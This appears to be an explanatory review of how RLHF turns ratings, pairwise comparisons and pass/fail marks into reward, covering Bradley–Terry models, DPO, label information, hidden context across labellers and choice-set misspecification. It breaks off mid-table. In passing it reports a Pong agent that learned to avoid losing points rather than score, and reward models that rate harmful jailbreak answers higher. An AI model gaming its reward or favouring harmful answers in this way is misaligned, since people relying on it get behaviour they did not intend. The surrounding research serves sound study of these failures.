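# Fixed feedback forms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and learning from natural behaviour instead

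## How ratings, comparisons and pass/fail marks become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a number for how well each attempt went. For chess, a programmer can write a rule that computes the reward, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a helpful answer or a tactful email. In RLHF, people judge a sample of the system's outputs, and developers fit a second model to predict those judgements and use its predictions as the reward.

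The modern form of the method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They trained a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 answers, which took people less than an hour to give. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward rule for the backflip by hand, and got a clumsier flip. Five years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model built to continue whatever text it received, and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those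 of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

The example from here on is a user's request for a short email telling a manager how a website move is going. The user supplies three facts: the files have been transferred, testing is running a week late, and the launch date is still 14 May. The model writes three drafts.

- Draft A gives all three facts in four plain sentences.
- Draft B gives all three facts too, but takes three chatty paragraphs and mentions the delay near the end.
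- Draft C is two cheerful sentences and leaves the delay out.

### The three steps

Training starts from a model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate good answers written by people. The first step of RLHF itself is to collect judgements of that model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 requests.

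The second step is to fit the reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a request and an answer and outputs one number. Developers adjust it until its numbers match the judgements as closely as possible. They use a second model because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is more than people can mark. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people saw less than 1% of what the system did. A fitted reward model can score any number of emails that no person has read.

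In the third step the model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm (for InstructGPT it was one named proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this step as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

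Here x is the request, y the answer, r the reward model's score and π the policy. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's answers of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the policy gives an answer divided by the probability the reference model gives it. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In practice, developers subtract β times each answer's logarithm from that answer's score.

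Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. Suppose draft A is 100 tokens long (the word pieces in which a language model writes) and training has made each token e (about 2.7) times as likely as before. The penalty is 100 × 0.02, or 2 points, so the change is a net gain only if it raises the reward by more than that. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what people judged, so a policy that moves far from such text can get meaningless high scores. Without the penalty, a policy may also produce the same high-scoring answer over and over.

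### Why the judgement needs a set form

A labeller who reads draft C might well write "you left out the one thing the manager has to know". That is a useful remark, but the usual way of fitting a reward model has no place for it. Fitting works by prediction. For each item judged, the model gives a probability to every answer the person could have given, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that came back. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put almost all kinds of feedback into this one frame. In its most common version,

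$$P(\text{label } l)=\frac{e^{u_l}}{\sum_{l'} e^{u_{l'}}}$$

where u is the value that the person, by assumption, attaches to each label, and the sum runs over every label the question allows.

The form has to be fixed because someone must be able to list the terms of the sum before training starts. A choice between A and B gives two terms, but an open comment box gives one for every possible comment, and each would need a stated link to the quality of the email. The designer therefore decides in advance on the list of labels (the choice set) and a rule for which behaviour each label stands for (the grounding function).

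The exponential is a conventional choice, and Kaufmann and colleagues list several other curves that researchers have used. They say the exponential is popular partly because it conveniently gives a closed formula for the gradient that training follows.

### Ratings

A Likert rating is a mark on a short ordered scale, such as 1 for poor to 5 for excellent. The simplest way to use one is regression, which treats the mark s as a number and penalises the squared difference between s and the reward model's score.

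$$\text{loss}=(r-s)^2$$

Suppose a labeller gives the three drafts 4, 4 and 2, and a half-trained reward model predicts 3.5, 3.8 and 3.0. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.04 and 1.00, and most of the correction goes to draft C, which the model had scored too high. Squared error also follows the rule about probabilities, because minimising it amounts to assuming that marks scatter around the prediction in a bell curve. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a variant for labels that are not numbers. People sorted actions into classes such as good, bad and goal reached, and the researchers gave each class a value and fitted those values by regression.

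Regression on ratings treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and one labeller's 4 as equal to another's, however strict either of them is. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent with them than with absolute scores. They also tested both kinds of target without human inconsistency, by having a program supply either perfect scores or perfect comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither kind was consistently better.

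### Comparisons

With pairwise comparisons the labeller only says which of two outputs is better. The standard way to turn such answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the formula above with two labels:

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives the middle expression, an S-shaped function called the sigmoid and written σ. The loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B) if the labeller chose A and −log σ(r_B − r_A) if the labeller chose B. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

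| Reward gap, A minus B | Predicted chance of preferring A | Loss if the labeller picks A | Loss if the labeller picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose the reward model currently scores drafts A, B and C at 2, 1 and −1, and the labeller prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The gap between A and B is 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.13 for B and C, and only 0.05 for A and C. Training will therefore mostly improve how well the model tells A from B, which the ratings couldn't help with because both drafts got a 4.

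The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores changes none of the predictions, so a reward model fitted this way has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. Comparisons also don't show whether the winning draft is any good, which matters more to the user. If all three emails had left out the delay, one of them would still have come first.

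Real pipelines also handle answers other than a simple preference. In the 2017 experiments, people could call two clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is clearly better. This caps the predicted probability that a clip is preferred at 0.95, however much the clips' predicted rewards differ. InstructGPT's labellers could also mark ties, but its developers dropped these before training the reward model. They split each ranking into pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

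### Pass/fail marks and thumbs

A pass/fail judgement looks at one output and asks whether it meets a stated standard. Code the mark y as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p = σ(r) be the reward model's predicted chance of a pass. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, is

$$\text{loss}=-\big[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

In this example, an email passes if it states every fact the user supplied and invents none. Drafts A and B pass and C fails. With the same scores as before (2, 1 and −1), the predicted chances of a pass are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, and the losses are 0.13, 0.31 and 0.31. This time the zero point matters, because adding 5 to every score would raise draft C's predicted chance of passing to 0.98 and its loss to about 4.

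In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls a model fitted to pass/fail marks an outcome reward model. Each answer gets its own label, so it doesn't have to be compared with another. The original versions predict the chance of a correct result at every token. Process reward models learn from a separate mark for each step of reasoning.

When a program can do the checking, developers can leave out the reward model and use the mark directly as the reward in the third step, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it suits mathematics and programming. For the emails, a 0/1 reward would push the policy away from C but would not distinguish between A and B. People could in principle supply the same reward, but they would have to mark every draft as training produced it.

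The thumbs-up button in a chat product produces the same kind of data as a pass/fail mark, one output with one of two marks, and the same loss can be used to train on it. But users have no written standard to apply, so a thumbs-up for draft B might be for the facts or for the friendly tone.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised goal given earlier, whose best possible policy has a known formula, and turned that formula round to express the reward through the policy: r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same request, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other:

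$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

If β is 0.1 and the policy makes draft A about 150 times as likely as the reference model does, and draft B about 150 times less likely, the implied reward gap is 1 and the loss is again 0.31. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred draft and lowers that of the other, with a stronger push for pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and steadier to train. People still have to compare drafts, though, because DPO needs preference pairs and can't use a lone thumbs-up. A later method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, learns directly from single marks.

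### Every task needs its own form

Everything specific to the task, in this case emails, is in the question, the scale, the instructions to labellers and the standard for a pass, rather than in these formulas. People have to write all four afresh for each kind of work. Three invented forms illustrate how little can be reused.

| Task | Question | Answers allowed | Instructions | Standard for a pass |
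|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a news article | Which summary better gives a reader the main points? | A, B or tie | Treat any detail missing from the article as an error, even a true one | Every claim appears in the article |
| Short program | Does it do what the specification requires? | Pass or fail | Run the tests; ignore style | All tests succeed within the time limit |
| Answer to a medical question | How accurate and safe is this for the person asking? | 1 to 5, plus yes/no for harmful advice | Clinicians only; put accuracy above warmth | No harmful advice, and a clear statement of when to see a doctor |

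The criteria in one row would make no sense for the task in another. A medical answer has no test suite, and a summary that adds a fact from outside its source has failed as a summary, even if the fact is true and helpful.

For general requests, the published instructions for InstructGPT required labellers to rate a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful one, except in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. A second sheet, for a test in which the model had to continue possibly offensive text politely, used different scales: 0 to 2 for how toxic the text was, −1 to 1 for how toxic it was compared with what one would expect, and 1 to 7 for how plausible the continuation was. Ouyang and colleagues kept revising the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. They stopped asking whether an output was "potentially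 harmful", because labellers had to guess too much about how somebody would use it, and asked narrower yes/no questions instead. They also had labellers put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Small wording choices in the instructions to raters affect what the trained system learns. The contractors in the 2017 study got only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For one four-legged robot, the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Partly because of that hint, their answers trained the robot better than perfect comparisons computed from the task's official reward. For the status email, someone must likewise decide whether leaving out a delay makes the email fail or only makes it worse, and the policy will learn whichever standard they choose.

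### What developers collect now

Feedback forms have changed less than the models since the 2017 and 2022 pipelines. According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, current in 2026, common practice is still to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information. Labellers often mark a preference on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then reduced the answers to A or B for training, as other projects have. This reduction discards the strength of each preference, so a labeller who found draft A much better than draft C but only slightly better than draft B would have contributed the same label for both comparisons.

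Developers also convert one form of feedback into another. One known method turns ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a request with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If drafts A, B and C had ratings of 4, 4 and 2, C would lose every pair, and the method would never pair A with B.

Users of AI products also give judgements. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked them to choose one. Arena, a public site for comparing models, does the same but also allows a tie. The Allen Institute for AI puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its demonstration models. Depending on the application, a company may train on these judgements or only use them to evaluate models.

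In mathematics and precise instruction-following, software now does much of the labelling. It can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or check that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, to use one of Lambert's examples. Rule-based checking predates the current models. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4's developers used the model itself as a set of classifiers to test outputs against human-written rules.

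Paid human comparisons remain expensive and slow to arrange. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, after the buyer and supplier have agreed on long instructions full of corner cases. The data also becomes less useful as the model changes, because comparisons help most when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. Christiano and colleagues found the same problem in 2017. When they gathered all their comparisons at the start, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Many newer teams avoid the expense by using a language model as the judge. It is unclear how far the leading laboratories do this, because the mix of human and AI judgements behind their latest models is not public. The largest recent human collections released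 for models come from Nvidia's HelpSteer series, whose third preference set appeared in 2025. Preference training is also now one of several stages, alongside imitation of good answers and training on verifiable rewards, and Lambert places most current innovation in the last of these.

### How much one label can carry

Each answer on a feedback form with n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when yes and no are equally likely.

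| Form | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, thumbs, or A against B | 2 | 1 bit |
| A, B or tie | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of three drafts | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine drafts | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

The last row helps explain a problem in the InstructGPT work. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, but together the pairs carry fewer than 36 bits of information, because most of them follow from the others. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one request together.

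These figures are upper bounds because they assume that every answer was equally likely beforehand and that the labeller makes no mistakes. Neither holds. If nine emails in ten pass, a pass/fail mark carries 0.47 bits on average. Noise takes away more. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose, crudely, that each comparison has a right answer and that labellers miss it independently and equally often. That level of agreement then means each is right about 84% of the time, and one comparison carries at most 0.36 bits about the right answer. (OpenAI described the backflip as needing around 900 bits of feedback, which is best read as a count of answers.)

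A label also adds little information if the reward model could already predict it. At a gap of 3, as between drafts A and C, the model gives a 95% probability that the labeller will choose the higher-scoring draft, so the answer provides only 0.28 bits of information on average. Christiano and colleagues tried to use their labellers' time better by fitting several reward models and asking people to compare the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

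## What a fixed form loses of a person's intention

A label that the reward model did not predict can still leave open what the person wanted. A user who gives draft B a thumbs-down may want it shorter, or may object only that it mentions the delay near the end. The thumbs-down is the same in both cases, though each calls for a different rewrite. Philosophers would say that the thumbs-down underdetermines the intention, meaning that several explanations fit it equally well. How far a response narrows down the explanations depends on what else the person could have done.

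### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, work this out for robots. They treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice, which the person makes roughly in line with how they want the robot to behave. To interpret it, a program needs a choice set and a grounding function, just as a feedback form does. They are written C and ψ here, and C may now include options nobody listed. Grounding is necessary because the reward applies only to behaviour. The sentence "avoid the rug" has no reward of its own, but a path around the rug does. The formula for labels carries over, with the probability of choosing option c proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

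$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the best option. This β is unrelated to the one in the RLHF training objective.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
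|---|---|---|
| Compares two outputs | Output 1 or output 2 | Each output stands for itself |
| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the person had expected it to do |
| Can switch the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Off: the robot's actions so far, then standing still; do nothing: carrying on |

For a comparison with β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again.

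The meaning of a reward or punishment is less obvious. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished robots relative to how they had expected the robots to behave, whereas a programmer might just feed +1 and −1 to the learning algorithm. On this reading, a thumbs-down for draft B means that the user prefers some other email, which they have only imagined.

The off switch becomes informative once doing nothing counts as an option. Suppose an assistant is about to send draft C and the user stops it. Sending is equally likely to be worth −2 or +1 to the user, and stopping is worth 0. With β at 1, the user would stop the assistant with probability 0.88 if sending is worth −2, and 0.27 if it is worth +1. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each value by the corresponding probability of stopping, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises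 the probability that sending was worth −2 from 0.50 to 0.77.

### A thumbs-down and a sentence

Suppose now that the model writes a new, rather breezy draft that mentions the project's budget, and the user dislikes it. Two intentions are equally likely beforehand: the user wants money kept out of emails to the manager, or wants a more formal tone. Let a thumbs-down have a probability of 0.60 under both. Then

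$$P(\text{no budget}\mid\text{thumbs-down})=\frac{0.5\times0.60}{0.5\times0.60+0.5\times0.60}=0.50$$

The mark has taught the system nothing about which intention holds, and any other probability in place of 0.60 would give the same result, as long as it was equal under both. Now let the user type "leave out the budget" instead, a reply with a probability of 0.30 if the budget is the problem and 0.02 if the tone is:

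$$P(\text{no budget}\mid\text{reply})=\frac{0.5\times0.30}{0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.02}=0.94$$

The relative likelihood matters here, and the reply is 15 times as likely under one intention as under the other. The figure of 0.30 is itself low because people can word a wish in so many ways.

The thumbs-down is still evidence against a third possibility, that the user was happy with the draft. A well-chosen question can also be almost as informative as the user's sentence. Suppose the user chooses between a formal draft that mentions the budget and a breezy one that doesn't. If they would pick the breezy one with probability 0.9 when the budget is the problem and 0.1 when the tone is, picking it raises the probability of the budget explanation to 0.90. But somebody has to suspect the budget before they can think of varying it, whereas the user who wrote the sentence raised the subject without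 being asked.

### Reasons

The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply the answer 35, or say that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. The mark would be the same for any mistake, whereas the remark about carrying applies to every later sum in which the pupil has to carry.

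A reward model fitted to comparisons has to infer why labellers preferred one response to another. Suppose they prefer email A to email B because B buries the news of a delay. A is also shorter and less chatty, and in this pair all three differences predict the label equally well. If the reward model learns to favour shorter emails, the error won't show until it scores a pair in which only the longer email opens with the bad news.

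Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a thin concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Helpfulness and honesty are thick concepts, which also describe the thing judged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model that lacks people's reasons for their preferences is unlikely to predict their judgements of new options in ways they would endorse. They suggest modelling a decision in stages. A labeller might evaluate each email for completeness, brevity and tact, weigh these against one another for this manager, and then pick one, but a comparison records only the pick. For a client, the same labeller might make the same evaluations and weigh them differently.

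Designers can recover some of a person's intention with separate scales for completeness and tone, but they must fix the list of possible reasons in advance. Free text avoids that, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that labellers take about three times as long to write feedback as to make a comparison. It also describes fitting written feedback into the usual pipeline as far from straightforward.

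### Different people, one score

Reward models usually learn from many people at once. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when those people differ in "hidden context", which it defines as any information that affects the feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from well-off families. Using invented values, suppose also that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to each of them, because it is a small nuisance, and +20 to each low-income student, while omitting it is worth 0 to everybody. The average value of a mention is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should include it. But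 80% of comparisons favour omitting it, so the fitted reward model will score omission about 1.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2).

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward models fitted in the standard way rank answers by their Borda count, at least with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. The Borda count is a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating another. It doesn't measure how much anyone cares. If the +20 were +2, a mention would be worth −0.4 on average, so the chatbot should leave it out, but the comparisons would still split 80 to 20. No method that uses only comparisons can distinguish these two situations, however many it collects, and the paper proves a general theorem to that effect.

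Ratings can help, because regression on people's true values converges on the average value. But real scales have a top and a bottom, which can hide how strongly some people feel. Suppose well-off users rate an answer with the mention 3 out of 5 and one without it 4, while low-income students rate them 5 and 1, the extremes of the scale. If the students are a fifth of users, both answers average 3.4. Giving strong feelings full weight is not always wise either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and note that people can gain by misreporting what they want under a Borda count.

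Hidden context is harmless if it only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, as a labeller's passing mood might, because the fitted ranking still matches the average. The ranking can stop matching the average when the context matters more for some answers than for others, as income does for the grant.

To test this on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a set of Anthropic's comparisons in which half the labels mark the more helpful and honest answer and half mark the more harmless one. The reward models aren't given the question each labeller was answering. The researchers then gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

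| Reward model trained on | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with labellers about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and cautious use of it | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy. The model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each answer, and the system uses the low end of it, so an answer with conflicting labels scores badly. The distributions also show that information is missing. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were mixed. So developers can detect part of this loss, and reduce its effects, without changing the form. The percentages in the table describe reward models, though, and chatbots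 trained with those models might behave differently.

This dataset includes a record of which question each labeller was answering, but often nobody knows whether disagreement between labellers comes from carelessness or a real difference in aims. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most methods sections gave no figures for agreement between labellers.

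### The wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when the designer is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

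Suppose the shopper is equally likely to prefer flashy packets or cheap ones, with a reward gap of 2, and buys a flashy one. If the robot assumes the shopper considered both options, the formula gives this purchase a probability of 0.88 for someone who prefers flashy packets and 0.12 for someone who prefers cheap ones, so the robot becomes 88% sure that the shopper prefers flashy packets. But the shopper noticed only the flashy packet and would have bought it with either preference, so the purchase is no evidence of which they prefer.

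A pairwise comparison can misrepresent a labeller's judgement even though both options are on the screen. If a labeller is comparing two draft emails, A and B, and misses B's sentence about a delay, they are really comparing A with an email that leaves the delay out. Thumbs up and down buttons are riskier, because a user with mixed feelings about B has no button for them. A user who presses neither button may be content, busy or unaware that the buttons exist, so a designer who counts silence as approval is assuming a choice that many users never made.

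Freedman and colleagues measured the damage with simulated people and robots on small grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person demonstrated a route, and the robot inferred the reward from it using either the right choice set or a wrong one. With randomly generated errors, the median damage was zero. The researchers also proved that errors cancel out on average under certain symmetry conditions, including that the person would give the same feedback from either set of options.

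Systematic errors did more harm. In one grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people plausibly would, and the best of those crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a lava-free route that never reached the goal. This small, natural mistake left the robot with badly wrong beliefs about the reward. Reaching the goal was worth 2, and the robot earned 0.666 less than it would have if it had known which routes the person considered. In the worst cases, a robot can learn the opposite of the truth. These are toy worlds, and the size of the effect in human labelling is unknown.

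### Choices and preferences

The discussion so far assumes that a choice reveals a preference once someone has correctly identified the options. Economists have long disputed this. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in classical models of utility, people have preferences and their choices follow from them. Revealed preference theory starts from the choices instead and treats a preference as a formal summary of them.

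Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace one objection back to Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), which argued that choosing something is different from judging it better. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is even consistent without looking beyond them to the person's aims, values or norms. In the email example, a labeller might follow a rule of politeness and never send the curtest message available. Offered drafts A and B, the labeller picks B because A is the curter. Offered the two-sentence draft C as well, the labeller picks A, which is no longer the curtest. To someone who doesn't know the rule, these choices look irrational, since adding C shouldn't change which of the other two is better. The exponential formula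 rules out any such effect on the odds between A and B.

Another objection is that people have preferences about their own preferences. Lambert and colleagues argue that this makes those preferences very hard to measure. They draw on Hirschman's *Against Parsimony* (2008, first printed in 1984), which criticises the economist's picture of an isolated individual who calculates costs and benefits and then chooses. A user might enjoy flattering answers but wish they didn't, and a thumbs-up would record only the enjoyment.

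Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target of training, partly because they think some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to material security without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A slight improvement to one option, such as a small grant to help with the move, would settle a tie but may not settle this choice. A form that offers "A, B or tie" has no label for such a case, and a single number for each option can't represent it.

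They conclude that an AI assistant should meet standards for good assistants that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, rather than aim to satisfy its user's preferences. They present this as a broad critical review with a research agenda, and they accept that learned rewards suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off. Their argument is only partly an objection to fixed forms. A pass/fail mark against an agreed standard for status emails would fit their proposal well, and better than users' spontaneous reactions, which express whatever each user happens to want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while using a system, so a system that satisfies those preferences may have done so by changing them. This applies to feedback from both buttons and conversation.

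### Does RLHF need fixed forms?

RLHF is often criticised for depending on set questions and answers. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), for example, argues that most RLHF systems rely on button presses, annotations or comparative labels that tire people and interrupt what they are doing. This is a fair description of common practice, but most definitions of RLHF in the literature do not require feedback to take these forms.

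Kaufmann and colleagues count corrections, advice about actions, implicit feedback and natural language as RLHF, along with comparisons and ratings, though they acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also includes natural language. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which covers robotics, includes behaviour captured by cameras and signals from brain-computer interfaces. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) still uses the term more narrowly, describing preference ranking as the basis of RLHF and listing implicit feedback as a separate type. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", but adds that developers don't often use the richer alternatives extensively.

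Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) offer the broadest framework in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They surveyed 141 papers and derived nine dimensions for classifying feedback and seven measures of its quality. The dimensions concern the person, the interface or the model. They define feedback as a measurement taken during an interaction, whether from a slider, a sentence or a sensor. Each measurement depends on a "feedback state": what the person knows and how tired they are, what the interface lets them do, and what stage the model has reached. In these terms, hidden context is the part of that state that the reward model never receives. Metz and colleagues want more expressive feedback for the person's sake, but they also require that a program can translate it into something a reward model can learn from.

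That translation needs its own assumptions. Jeon and colleagues fit language into their formalism by taking the possible instructions as the choice set and grounding each one in the behaviours consistent with it. They describe identifying those behaviours as a key difficulty. A robot that hears "do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. To see that this is wrong, it has to reason that a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so, which assumes that the choice set included an instruction to stay still. Inferring what people want from the state of their surroundings also needs assumptions. Jeon and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a robot infers from an untrodden carpet that people avoid walking on it, an inference that fails if the carpet has only just been laid.

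Some systems let people behave naturally but then convert that behaviour into the kind of feedback a form would collect. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes one that uses a trained model to map the emotions shown in people's faces onto explicit feedback.

With a language model, nobody has to list the possible comments in advance, because the model can assign a probability to any sentence, given a description of what the user wants. It could supply the 0.30 and 0.02 in the budget example, but those figures may be wrong. Many people who dislike a draft's tone may complain about whichever sentence annoyed them most. If the true probability of "leave out the budget" under the tone explanation is 0.15, the budget explanation should have a probability of 0.67, but the system has given it 0.94. Somebody also has to propose the candidate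 intentions.

No amount of behaviour removes the need for such assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an argument that behaviour alone can't distinguish a person who pursues their preferences from one who acts against them. In the exponential formula, flipping the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged, so someone who reliably picks the emails they like best looks exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who reliably picks the ones they like least. The same ambiguity affects a five-point scale, an edit and a shout. Lambert and colleagues also warn that developers may adopt signals such as time on a page, a closed tab or a repeated question without examining how the measurements interact with the setting they came from.

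A fixed form loses information when feedback is collected. A designer who fixes the form also fixes which intentions any one answer can distinguish, and follow-up questions help only with differences somebody has already thought of. Fixing a single form also discards the evidence in how people choose to respond. Jeon and colleagues point out that when a person switches a robot off, their decision not to correct it or explain is informative too. With natural feedback, developers have to guess less when designing the form and more when interpreting the responses. Mistakes in interpretation may be harder to spot but easier to revisit, since developers who keep the words "leave out the budget" can interpret them again next year with a better system, which they couldn't do if they had kept only a thumbs-down.

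## Experiments that vary the form of feedback

Several research groups have tested how much the form of feedback matters by keeping the task the same and changing how the judge has to answer.

### The same answers, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early comparison of ratings and pairwise choices for language models in *Peering Through Preferences*. They took 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the answers in pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three people's judgements of each answer or pair and converted the ratings into preferences, so an answer rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4.

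The two forms gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both forms of feedback on 42,000 pairs, they differed for 58%. (These figures follow the paper's tables; its introduction swaps them.) For the human judges, the pairs divided as follows.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
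| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

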